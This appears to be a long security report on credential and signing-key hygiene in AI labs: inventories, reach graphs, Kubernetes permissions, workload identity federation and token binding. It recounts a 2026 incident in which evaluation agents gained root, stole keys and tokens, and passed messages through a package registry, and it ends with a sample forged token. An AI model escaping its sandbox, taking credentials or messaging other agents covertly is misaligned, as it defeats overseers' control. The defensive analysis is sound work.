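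Many security engineers consider the case an ordinary failure of isolation. Horatau objects that OpenAI placed a shared service with internet access inside the boundary meant to contain hostile code. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian report on TechCrunch interviews, quotes several specialists who agree, including Jake Williams, who called the case a huge failure of control by OpenAI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the pressure off the company, even though people chose to switch off the safeguards.

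Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, suggested in an interview with The Stack that an agent instead ask a person or a separate agent for a package, which they would place in a read-only location. This would have prevented agents from using the registry to exchange messages or get out, but researchers would have had to wait longer for software.

Some of the July criticism does not match what OpenAI published later. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff had allowed the evaluation to continue, but Keirstead thought the environment had apparently had no monitoring beyond recordings of the models' output. OpenAI's August report describes two agents getting root access on 9 July in the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes, whereas The Stack had concluded from the early disclosures that the sandbox design was not the problem.

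The engineers' view best explains why the agents got so far. The shared credential, anonymous write access, overly broad service accounts and a signing key that the registry's own code could read would also have helped a human intruder. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that agent groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege remains vital.

It is a weaker explanation for how quickly the agents found and combined these faults. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, researchers who studied the Hugging Face timeline thought the techniques were old ones that any capable human team would use. But in OpenAI's registry, the agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in under three weeks. They also shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

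The signing key could be used a second time only because ordinary code could copy it, the registry still accepted it six days later, and the agents had left it, with working tools, where a different model could find it. The first two are ordinary faults, but the agents' habit of sharing is unusual, since human thieves would normally keep a stolen key to themselves.

Defenders would make mostly the same repairs under either view, but OpenAI's is a reason to make them sooner and to rely less on any single one. The agents were writing to the registry again within three days of the July rebuild. JFrog, which makes the registry software, now advises defenders to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

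## Finding out what each credential can reach, and narrowing it

The agents in July 2026 moved from one credential to the next, and most of those credentials existed for ordinary reasons. A lab can find and close such paths in its own systems before an intruder uses them by listing its credentials, working out what each one can reach, and removing the access that nobody needs. There may be no time to do this during an attack. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who went from first access to administrator rights in an Amazon cloud environment in eight minutes.

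### Listing the credentials

An inventory needs to record each credential's owner, where copies are stored, what it can access, when it expires and when it was last used. The owner is the person who can approve replacing it. The list of copies shows where a thief could find the credential and which programs will stop working when it changes. The date of last use is often the most practical field, because a credential that no program has used for months is usually the easiest to remove.

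The quickest way to start an inventory is with the systems that issue credentials. Cloud accounts, code hosts and registries can usually list the keys they have issued, and many also record when each key was last used. Kubernetes keeps no list of its short-lived tokens, so the inventory should list the service accounts instead, along with any permanent tokens administrators have created by hand.

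Issuers' lists don't show where the copies are, and they leave out credentials from outside services that the security team has never heard of. Finding those means searching the lab's own files:

| Place to search | What is often there | What a quick search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Cloud keys and database passwords | Values that a program receives only when it starts |
| Secret objects | Keys for many programs in one record | Values in encoded form, which a plain text search does not match |
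| Build systems | Tokens that can publish packages or change code | Values that a build printed in an old log |
| Caches and container images | Saved logins | Files that a later layer of the image deletes but an earlier one still contains |
| Notebooks | Keys that a researcher pasted in to save time | Saved output, and older versions in the code repository |
| Datasets | Keys inside copied code and web pages | Compressed archives |
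| Prompts to outside model providers | Anything an AI agent could read | Copies in other companies' logs |

The inventory should not contain the secrets, because anyone who stole it would then have all of them. It can instead store a fingerprint of each one, a short value computed from the secret, which lets staff recognise two copies of the same key. For passwords that people made up, the computation should include a further secret value, because a thief could otherwise compute the fingerprints of likely passwords and look for matches.

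Credentials in datasets are easy to overlook. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey searched all 187 million files in the site's public datasets and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to a store of personal data that, by Ayrey's estimate, covered about 3.7% of the world's population. The 14 user tokens that OpenAI's agents found on 10 July were also in a public dataset.

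Environment variables are often kept in a file next to the program, and a badly configured web server will send that file to anyone who asks. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security writer hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers that offered fake Amazon keys in such files. Six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 of the keys in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the key to run an AI model at the owner's expense. A lab cannot count on noticing a leak and changing the key that quickly.

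AI gateways, which pass an organisation's requests on to several model providers, need a separate search because they collect many credentials in one place. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromise of the LiteLLM gateway and reports that the software may hold or fetch providers' keys, its own master keys, records of the keys it has issued to users, and database logins.

### Moore's experiment with planted keys

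Credentials can leave the lab in prompts. An AI coding agent may read a configuration file and include it in a request, which may then pass through several companies. Routers such as OpenRouter accept requests through one interface and forward them to inference providers, the companies that run the models.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment on what happens to prompts after they are sent. Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer, sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, decoys that alert their owner when someone uses them. Each prompt had its own web address and its own set of fake credentials, including keys to an empty Amazon account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Any use of a decoy therefore proved that someone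 had read the prompt containing it, as Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains.

The decoys revealed breaches at at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 Amazon keys, tested some within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The same systems handled real customers' prompts, which the thieves almost certainly copied too. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that none of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

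Resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging. Some providers also appeared to ignore privacy settings, including Zero Data Retention, under which a provider is not supposed to routinely store prompts after processing them. Dragos found that prompts sent to US providers had gone on to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

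On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (providers' entry points for particular models). By 1 December it had not named the three. Together AI, Phala and Novita have published explanations of their own incidents. ENTER.CO summarises these explanations in *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and identifies the three companies as the removed providers, but Network Security Magazine treats that link as unconfirmed.

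Novita said it had sent some requests to another company's service because of a routing mistake. Phala said an attacker had broken into one of its servers and taken application credentials. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a code repository, and an outsider had used that credential to download stored samples of customers' prompts.

Two hundred stolen keys from two million prompts is a rate of one in 10,000, but a lab can't use this as its own risk, which depends on the providers that handle its prompts. The number of breaches is a minimum, because it leaves out any thief who read the prompts without using the decoys. Visits to planted links are weaker evidence of a breach than logins with planted keys, because software sometimes opens links automatically.

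The safest assumption for the inventory is that any credential an agent could have put in a prompt also exists outside the lab. Filters can remove keys in known formats from outgoing prompts, but many passwords have no recognisable format. Keeping live credentials out of files that agents can read is more reliable than filtering.

### Calculating reach

The inventory shows what each credential opens directly. To find its reach, a lab can treat its credentials and systems as points in a graph. An arrow runs from one point to another wherever control of the first gives access to the second. The calculation starts from one point, adds everything that its arrows lead to, and repeats this for the newly added points until a round adds nothing:

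```
R(0)    =  the starting point
R(k+1)  =  R(k), plus everything that the members of R(k) open
reach   =  R(k), once R(k+1) = R(k)
```

Some access requires two things at once, such as a password and a connection to the right network. The calculation should add the target to the set only when the set already contains both. A lab should run the calculation from every place an intruder might start, especially sandboxes, machines that process uploaded files, and employees' laptops.

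The hardest part is finding all the arrows, because some permissions in Kubernetes include others that their names don't mention. The command `kubectl auth can-i --list` shows what an account may do directly in a namespace, and an administrator then has to add what follows from it:

| Permission | What its holder also gets |
|---|---|
| Create pods in a namespace | The powers of every service account there, and the contents of every Secret object there |
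| Create jobs or deployments | The same, because Kubernetes creates the pods for them |
| Create tokens for a service account | All the powers of that account |
| List Secret objects | Their contents, even without permission to read them one by one |
| Bind roles that the holder does not have | The powers in those roles |

Permissions alone still understate what an intruder can reach, because an intruder can also exploit software flaws, as the agents did in OpenAI's registry. A lab can account for this by adding a second kind of arrow, from untrusted code to every service it can contact, and running the calculation with and without these arrows.

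### An invented lab, before and after

Suppose a lab has three clusters, one for evaluation, one for training and one for serving models to customers. Its evaluation sandboxes are pods in the first cluster. It also has an artifact registry and a secrets store with 60 secrets in it. Over the years its staff have made these grants:

1. Every sandbox can download packages from the registry.
2. The registry's server can read all 60 secrets, although it needs only two, a database password and a storage key.
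3. The sandboxes' service account can create pods anywhere in the evaluation cluster, because an early test program used to start its own helpers.
4. A program in the evaluation cluster that hands out secrets to tests can read all 60.
5. One of the 60 secrets is the build system's deployment credential, which has cluster-admin rights on all three clusters.

An intruder running code in a sandbox uses a flaw in the registry to run code on the registry's server. The intruder still doesn't control what the clusters run, because the clusters accept only container images signed by the build system.

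The first round of the calculation adds the registry's server and the right to create pods. The second round adds all 60 secrets, which either of these can reach, because the server can read them and a new pod can run under the service account of the program that hands them out. The third round adds cluster-admin on all three clusters, and the fourth adds nothing.

The lab can now try removing the two grants that look least necessary:

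| Change | Secrets the intruder can read | Clusters the intruder controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3 |
| Let the registry's server read only its own two secrets | 60 | 3 |
| Take away the sandboxes' right to create pods | 60 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Making only one of these changes achieves nothing, because the other route to the store remains open. An engineer who tried them one at a time might well conclude that neither was worth making.

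Moving the deployment credential out of the store would be enough to protect the training and serving clusters, but the intruder would still have the other 59 secrets and could create pods throughout the evaluation cluster. Replacing the deployment credential with three, one for each cluster, would not help if the lab kept all three in the same store.

The result is unreliable if the map misses a path. If the clusters accepted unsigned images, the intruder could swap an image in the registry and reach all three clusters even after both changes. The map also leaves out an escape from the sandbox to its node, which would give the intruder the tokens of every other pod on that node. If one of those pods belonged to the program that hands out secrets, the intruder could reach all 60 secrets again. That program should therefore run on machines that never run sandboxes.

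### Narrowing what pods can do

An administrator can keep service-account tokens out of pods that don't need them by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on the pod or its service account. An intruder in the pod then has no mounted token for logging in to the API server, but can still read any passwords in the environment. Most training and evaluation jobs never call the API server, so the change doesn't affect them. The few that do will fail immediately, and an administrator can exempt them.

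Blocking the metadata service stops code in a pod from picking up the machine's cloud role. On Amazon's cloud, administrators can require the newer version of the service and set its "hop limit" to one, which stops its replies from reaching pods that have a separate network. A Kubernetes network policy can also block the service's address, but only if the cluster's networking software enforces such policies. Pods that share the machine's network can get around both measures, so an admission rule should forbid untrusted jobs from sharing it. Some programs will turn out to have relied on the machine's role to reach storage, and each will need its own role.

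Administrators can confine an account to one namespace by binding its role there instead of across the whole cluster. Kubernetes roles can only grant permissions, not deny them, so a single forgotten cluster-wide binding cancels the benefit. Namespaces also don't separate machines, so pods from two namespaces can run on the same node. The main drawback is the administrative work, since a lab with 30 teams needs at least 30 bindings where one used to be enough. Some tools, such as monitoring software, still need cluster-wide access.

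The right to create pods is harder to remove, because researchers use it whenever they start a job. A job service can hold the right instead. Researchers send it a description of the job, and it creates the pod from an approved template under a fixed service account. Someone then has to maintain the templates, researchers with unusual experiments have to wait for new templates, and the job service becomes a valuable target for attackers.

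An easier option is to let each team create pods only in a namespace that has no powerful service accounts and no Secret objects that the team shouldn't read. Kubernetes also has built-in rules that reject pods with full access to their node, like the pod that gave the agents root at Hugging Face. These rules don't prevent a pod from running under another service account in its namespace, so the lab still has to choose carefully what goes into each namespace.

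Few programs need to request tokens for other service accounts, and most labs could remove that right without disrupting anyone. Nodes do need it, but Kubernetes can restrict a node to requesting tokens for the pods it is currently running. This helps only if pods with powerful service accounts are kept off nodes that run untrusted code. Some software, including parts of many storage drivers, has to run on every node, so the only protection is to give it a role with very few permissions.

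### Secrets, build tokens and AI agents

Kubernetes can let an account read a single named Secret object. If every program has its own object, it can read only the keys it uses, provided that its account can't also list the objects. Hugging Face instead had 136 keys in one object, but even if they had been split up, an intruder whose identity could read every object would still have collected them all. If five programs share a database password, giving each its own object means updating five copies whenever the password changes. Giving each program its own database account avoids this and makes the database's logs more useful, but takes longer to set up.

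An AI gateway's credentials also need narrowing. A lab can run separate gateways for evaluations and production, each with its own provider keys and spending limits, so that a break-in at the evaluation gateway does not expose the production one.

GitHub automatically creates a token for each build job. The token covers only the repository that contains the build's instructions, it expires when the job ends, and administrators can make it read-only by default. Builds that use a second repository need another credential. Teams are often tempted to use an engineer's personal token, which may open everything the engineer can. An application that the lab installs for this purpose, with access only to selected repositories, takes more work but can reach much less.

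Even a token for one repository can do a lot of damage if that repository publishes popular software. On 11 May 2026, a worm took a token from the memory of a machine running a build for TanStack, a family of web-programming tools. It used the project's release system to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to VentureBeat. Requiring a person to approve each release would have been a better defence than narrowing the token, but it would also delay every legitimate release.

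If each evaluation run has its own identity, instead of a shared credential like OpenAI's, investigators can stop one run without stopping the others. But separate identities don't narrow access by themselves. If a thousand runs can each write to the registry, they can still use it to pass messages to each other. The lab also needs a program to create and delete the identities, and that program will have powerful rights.

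AI coding agents often run under an engineer's login. The agent can then do whatever the engineer can, and the logs don't show which of them took an action. Giving each agent its own account, with access to one repository and no permission to publish, limits what an outsider gains from a mistake like the one at Together AI. The engineer has to step in more often, since the agent will sometimes need a file from outside that repository.

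### The Vercel breach of April 2026

Employees can also grant access that no administrator has reviewed. When an employee connects an outside application to a Google account, Google shows the permissions the application requests and, if the employee agrees, issues the application an OAuth token. The application's maker stores the token on its own servers and can use it without the employee's password.

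An intruder used this kind of access to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. A Vercel employee used an AI tool made by Context.ai, a small company. Trend Micro traces the case to about February 2026, when data-stealing malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. The Hacker News reported that Context.ai later found the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

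According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there moved into Vercel's internal systems. There the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read the value back, but customers had to remember to do this. The intruder could read the variables that weren't marked. Vercel told the affected customers to replace any credentials stored in those variables, such as API keys, database credentials and signing keys. It also warned that deleting a project is not enough, because the keys may still open other systems. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

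Context.ai said Vercel was not a customer, so a review of Vercel's official suppliers could easily have missed it. The inventory should include Google Workspace's list of the applications that staff have connected. Administrators can also require approval before a new application gets access to company accounts, though researchers then have to wait before trying a new tool. Approval should depend on which permissions the tool requests, because an intruder may later break into even a reputable company.

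Vercel's logs recorded each time someone read an environment variable, while Hugging Face's workers kept no record of who read their environment. By reviewing those logs, Vercel found a few more accounts that the intruder had compromised, and others whose signs of compromise seemed unrelated to the April breach. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

### The cost to researchers

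Narrow access sometimes slows research down, which is a common objection to it. A training job that stops overnight because it lacks one permission can leave expensive processors idle until morning. People who have lost a night's work this way will understandably ask for broad access the next time.

Narrowing a credential takes the least work when the program using it does the same thing every day. The logs of an upload job or a build step show nearly everything it needs, and software can write a role from them. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, for instance, can draft a policy from up to 90 days of activity logs, and open-source tools do something similar with Kubernetes API server logs. Before switching to the new role, engineers can check whether it would have permitted all of the previous month's requests.

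Roles built from logs leave out rare tasks, such as restoring a database from a backup, and so may block them in an emergency. They also permit any unnecessary access that the logs recorded. If a program reads 60 secrets when it starts but uses only two, the new role will permit all 60 reads. Amazon's tool does not identify individual actions for some kinds of activity, including reading and writing stored files, so someone has to write the rules for checkpoint storage by hand.

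Logs help least with exploratory work, because a researcher in a notebook may need a different dataset every day. Exceptions accumulate in exploratory work, debugging, and services that several teams share. It usually works better to give researchers broad rights in a namespace with no production credentials, and to grant anything further for a few hours at a time. Each exception needs an owner and an end date, or access granted for an afternoon's debugging can remain long after the work is done.

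The reach calculation suggests starting with the sandboxes' credentials. Hostile code is most likely to run in the sandboxes, and narrowing their access barely affects researchers, who seldom work inside them. Connectors, storage drivers and build systems should come next, because there are few of them and each can reach a great deal. Narrowing individual researchers' roles causes the most complaints and can wait until last.

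### Noticing when it fails

A role that is too narrow is easy to notice because jobs stop with error 403 and the missing permission appears in the log. A role that is too broad produces no errors, so someone has to look for it. A lab can rerun the reach calculation after every permission change and compare the result with the previous one. In the invented lab, an automatic check could reject any change that lets a sandbox reach more than the registry's two secrets. A growing number of exceptions with no end date is another warning sign.

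Refused requests may also come from an intruder. If a pod that has never called the API server requests Secret objects, the refusal should trigger an alert. The API server at Hugging Face refused this kind of request from one of the GPT-5.6 agents.

Decoys like Moore's are useful inside a lab too, because no legitimate program has a reason to use them. Staff can put one in each kind of place the inventory covers, including the files that AI agents read. The thieves hrbrmstr observed would have set off an alarm within ten seconds. Those in the Dragos experiment sometimes waited hours. A careful thief might never try the decoy, so an unused decoy doesn't prove that the real keys beside it are safe.

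## Replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones

On 2 March 2025 an automated scanner from the security company GitGuardian found an API key in a public GitHub repository. The key belonged to an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and GitGuardian warned the employee. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, some of them unreleased and some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

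xAI told GitGuardian to file a report through its bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository was gone from GitHub. Deleting a repository doesn't disable a key, however, and anyone who had already copied this one could have used it until xAI revoked it.

### The key theft at METR

An intruder used a stolen METR API key for three weeks in 2026. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon, behind a Google login. The researcher had built the application largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, so anyone on the internet could reach the machine for several days. The intruder asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it.

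METR (2026) estimates that the thief used about $600,000 worth of model credits. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR found no sign that the thief had reached anything more sensitive.

Nobody noticed for three weeks, partly because METR's normal work looks much like abuse. Its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens (the units of text that models process), and its staff were used to seeing odd errors about usage limits, many of them false alarms. Only some users of METR's usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding those limits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

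### How long a stolen credential works

A stolen credential works until it expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first:

```
exposure  =  the shorter of:  time from theft to expiry
                              time from theft to revocation
```

Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, working out which credential was stolen, and making every verifier reject it. At xAI, a warning reached an employee on the first day, but the key still worked at least 59 days later. A one-hour token in the same repository would have expired on schedule even if nobody had read the warning.

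The cost of a theft also depends on how long it lasts. METR's thief used an average of about $1,200 of credits an hour. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a faster case. Three developers in Mexico who usually spent $180 a month on AI services received a bill for $82,314 after two days of unauthorised use, or about $1,700 an hour.

Many credentials in labs, such as the 24-hour tokens at Hugging Face and the one-year tokens from OpenAI's registry, last far longer than an hour. But even an hour is enough time for an intruder as fast as the one Brucato and Clark described, so a short lifetime can't replace narrow permissions.

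### Getting a token without a stored secret

A program that needs a new token every hour has to fetch it automatically. Storing a permanent password for this would defeat the purpose of short-lived tokens, because a thief who stole the password could fetch tokens too. Engineers sometimes call that first secret "credential zero" (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*).

Workload identity federation removes the need for long-lived credentials. A workload is a running program with a particular job. The platform that runs it, such as Kubernetes or a cloud provider, can identify it because the platform started it. With federation, the platform signs a statement of the workload's identity, and another service accepts that statement. Most platforms follow the OpenID Connect standard and issue the statement as a JWT.

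Suppose an evaluation program in a lab's Kubernetes cluster needs to call Anthropic's Claude models. An administrator first registers the cluster as a trusted issuer and writes a rule linking the program's identity to a service account at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes what happens after that:

1. Kubernetes writes a short-lived identity token, signed by the cluster, into the program's pod.
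2. The program sends this token to Anthropic and specifies which rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the cluster's public key, and checks that the claims in the token match the rule.
4. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. It lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours.
5. The program uses the access token for its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

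The program's code, settings and container image contain no long-lived secret. The identity token in the pod is still worth stealing, but by default Anthropic accepts a token with a unique ID only once.

Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the same pattern for OpenAI's API and, in beta, for its coding agent Codex. An OpenAI token never outlives the identity token exchanged for it, while an Anthropic token can last up to twice the identity token's remaining life. A thief who exchanges an identity token with ten minutes left could therefore get 20 minutes of access to Claude.

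Anthropic's software looks for a permanent API key before it tries federation, so a program with both will keep using the key. Anthropic advises teams to set up federation alongside the key, remove the key from every place that supplies it, check that the program now uses federation, and then delete the key. A stolen copy of the key will work until the team deletes the key.

### Publishing from a build system

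Build systems often hold a permanent token for publishing software or models. Hugging Face has offered an alternative since 8 June 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A model's maintainers register the GitHub repository that may publish it, and preferably also the branch and the workflow (the file of build instructions). When the build runs, GitHub signs an identity token describing the job. Hugging Face checks this token against the registration and returns another that can write only to that model's repository and expires after an hour.

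Hugging Face's personal tokens, by contrast, last until someone revokes them. If the 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found had come from the new method, they would very probably have expired before the agents found them.

If the registration names only the repository, any workflow on any branch can publish. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* recommends adding the workflow and branch, and all three must match exactly. The Python package index, PyPI, uses the same kind of exchange and also checks the repository owner's ID, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. Without this check, someone could take over an abandoned account name and publish under it.

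Short-lived credentials don't help if hostile code runs inside the approved build. The TanStack worm took only six minutes, well within the lifetime of a one-hour token.

### SPIFFE on a lab's own machines

A lab that runs its own machines, or rents from several providers, may not have one platform that can identify every program. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities that work across platforms, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE has a central server and an agent on each machine (an ordinary program, not an AI agent). SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the process, which in simplified form is:

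1. The agent proves to the server which machine it is on. It might use a document from the cloud provider, or a private key locked in the machine's security chip.
2. The server sends the agent a list of the workloads that may run there, with the features that identify each one.
3. A program on the machine asks the agent for an identity. It presents no password.
4. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling, and may ask Kubernetes which service account the process runs under. It compares the answers with the list.
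5. If they match, the program receives a private key and a certificate, which is a signed document linking the key to the program's identity.

By default, these certificates last an hour, and the agent replaces them automatically. SPIRE can issue JWTs instead, but SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a JWT can reuse it. A program using a certificate never sends its private key over the network.

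SPIFFE relies on programs on the same machine being unable to steal each other's credentials. An intruder with root access, like the agents at Hugging Face, can steal them and may obtain any identity the server allows on that machine. The server should therefore allow few identities on each machine, especially where untrusted code runs. SPIFFE also only identifies a program, so each service still has to decide what that program may do.

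### Tokens bound to a key

An issuer can tie a token to a private key. The verifier then accepts the token only from someone who proves they hold the key, so an attacker who steals only the token cannot use it.

One way to do this is with mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* defines tokens tied to the client's certificate. The issuer records the certificate's fingerprint with the token, and the verifier rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate.

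Mutual TLS is awkward for some programs, particularly those that run in web browsers. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't depend on the connection. The client creates a pair of keys and proves that it holds the private one when it requests a token. With every later request, it sends a new signed proof that includes the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a fingerprint of the token. The server checks that the proof matches both the request and the key tied to the token.

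If a thief also copies a proof, it works only for the same method and address. Servers should accept each proof for only seconds or minutes, and they can remember its unique ID to reject a second use. The proof doesn't cover the request's content, so DPoP still relies on TLS to prevent changes to that content in transit.

Where the client keeps its private key matters most. If the key is in a file next to the token, an intruder will copy both. A hardware security module or security chip prevents the key from being copied, but Fett and colleagues warn that an intruder running code on the client can still have the key sign new proofs while the client is online. The intruder can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them later from another machine. Servers can block these prepared proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

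Bound tokens would have made it harder for the agents to share credentials on their message board in July 2026, but would have done little against an agent already on the machine that held the key.

A service can require a certificate with every request without binding the access token to a particular certificate. OpenAI lets customers exchange a certificate for an access token, then requires both a token and a certificate with each API request. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* says the second certificate can differ from the first, as long as it satisfies the same policy. Someone outside the customer's organisation who steals only the token can't use it. But if every machine in a lab has an acceptable certificate, an intruder on one machine can use a token stolen from any other. OpenAI also doesn't check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate,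 so administrators have to block a stolen one through their own settings.

### When the intruder stays inside

Short-lived credentials don't keep out an intruder who is still inside the workload and can read each new token. METR's intruder had added a login key to the researcher's machine for lasting access, and could have come back every hour to read the new token.

Federation might have helped METR in another way. The researcher used a personal machine outside METR's infrastructure. Under a rule that accepted only METR's own workloads, that machine could not have obtained a token, and the researcher would have had to run the agents somewhere METR controlled.

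Even if an intruder can renew a token, defenders can stop the renewals by deleting the pod or shutting down the machine. The intruder's last token then expires within the hour, whereas a copied permanent key would keep working. Single-use identity tokens can also reveal an intruder. If a thief exchanges one before the real program does, the program's attempt fails, and Anthropic records the reuse in the customer's authentication history. Most such failures come from programs that retry badly, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

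### Training runs that last for weeks

The most serious practical objection to short-lived credentials is that a long job can fail when a renewal fails. A 30-day run on 64 machines, with one renewal per machine each hour, needs 46,080 renewals. If one renewal in 100,000 fails permanently, and any such failure stops the run, there is about a 37% chance that the run stops before it finishes.

Starting renewal early prevents most of these failures. A program that first tries to renew its one-hour token after 30 minutes has another 30 minutes to retry. Anthropic's software first tries two minutes before expiry and reports an error if it still has no new token 30 seconds before expiry. That is reasonable for a program that can repeat a failed request, but a training job needs more time to retry.

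Keeping the credential out of the training job is safer still. A separate upload job, like the one in *K2-Horizon*, can hold it. If that job can't renew its token, training can continue while the checkpoints wait on the local file system. The lab then has hours to fix the problem before local storage fills up or a failure destroys the only copy.

Some programs read a token once, when they start, and fail as soon as it expires. A rehearsal with ten-minute tokens will reveal most of these programs before an expensive run begins.

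### The issuer as a target

With short-lived tokens, almost every program depends on the issuer. If an outage outlasts the tokens, those programs will stop working. A second server helps, and SPIRE can also arrange its servers in levels so that the lower ones keep issuing identities while the top one is down. Engineers may need a token from the issuer before they can log in and repair it, so the lab should keep one emergency credential offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

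A break-in at the issuer is worse than an outage. Vega warns that someone who breaks into the SPIRE server's database could register their own programs, which would then receive genuine identities, or add their own keys to those that verifiers trust. Extra servers don't reduce this risk, because they share the database. Dividing the lab into several trust domains, each with its own issuer, limits how much one break-in exposes. The issuer's signing key needs separate protection, which the next section covers.

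Federation also requires a lab to trust outside platforms. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the tokens. A lab that lets builds on GitHub log in to its storage has to protect its GitHub repositories as carefully as the storage.

### Choosing a lifetime

The shortest possible lifetime is rarely the best. Suppose 10,000 programs renew halfway through the life of their tokens. With one-hour tokens the issuer handles about six requests a second, and with five-minute tokens about 67. The programs can also survive an outage of only two and a half minutes instead of half an hour. These are reasonable starting points:

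| Use | Lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sandbox fetching packages | 10 to 15 minutes | Hostile code is likely, and a failed test is cheap to repeat |
| Build that publishes software or a model | The length of the job, up to an hour | The job needs nothing after it ends |
| Program calling a model's API | 10 minutes to an hour | Standard software renews the token |
| Checkpoint upload | 1 to 4 hours, renewed halfway | The upload can survive an outage of up to two hours |
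| Researcher's login | One working day | Frequent logins tempt people to save passwords |
| Administrator's access | 15 minutes to an hour, on request | A thief could do the most damage with it |

The credential for uploading checkpoints can last longer only if its permissions are narrow. A token that can add new checkpoints but can't read or change existing ones is of little use to a thief, even if it's valid for four hours.

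### Keys that have to stay

Some services accept only permanent keys. OpenAI supports federation for ordinary requests but requires an admin API key for managing an organisation's account, according to its *Workload identity token exchange*. Anthropic's federation also covers administration. Replacing permanent keys on a schedule can still leave a leaked key valid for weeks. With replacement every 90 days, the key leaked at xAI could have stayed valid for the same 59 days.

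A spending cap works even when nobody is watching. At the rate in Maruccia's example, a $1,000 cap would have stopped the thief in about 35 minutes. A cap can also stop a legitimate evaluation, so a lab needs a quick way to raise it. Some providers don't offer caps. A cap limits only the bill, so a thief can still read a lot of private data for very little money.

If the provider supports IP address limits, the lab can make a key work only from the lab's network. A stranger who found the key on GitHub couldn't use it from outside that network. These limits don't stop an intruder who is already inside, and staff who work from home have to connect through a VPN.

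Alerts are the weakest of these measures, because someone has to read them in time. After the theft, METR added spending alerts where it could and began monitoring for unusual use of its keys. An organisation like METR, which routinely runs large evaluations, would have to set a single organisation-wide spending threshold very high. Giving each evaluation its own key makes alerts much more precise, since any use of the key after the evaluation ends is suspicious.

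An alert should also reach someone who can revoke the key, but GitGuardian's first warning went only to the employee who had leaked it. Hugging Face has gone further than most providers with a service, described in *User access tokens*, that lets anyone who finds a leaked token revoke it immediately, without any rights over the owner's account. The owner gets an email and has to create a new token. This can interrupt the owner's work without warning, but such a system would have let GitGuardian disable xAI's key on 2 March.

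## Keeping signing keys out of an attacker's hands

The security of every short-lived token depends on the key that signs it. Expiry times, audience limits and logs of issued tokens apply only to tokens that come from the issuer, and an attacker who steals the key can sign tokens without the issuer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents copied two signing keys, one from Hugging Face and one from OpenAI itself.

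### One forged token, claim by claim

Suppose an intruder copies the signing key of the research cluster whose upload job logs in to the checkpoint store. The upload job can only add checkpoints, and the intruder wants to read them all. An account called `checkpoint-admin` can do that, so the intruder writes a token for it:

```
header      {"alg": "RS256", "typ": "JWT"}

claims      {"iss": "research-cluster",
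             "sub": "system:serviceaccount:storage:checkpoint-admin",
             "aud": "checkpoint-store",
             "iat": 1729602000,
             "exp": 1729605600,
             "jti": "k9"}

signature   computed with the stolen key, and therefore valid
```

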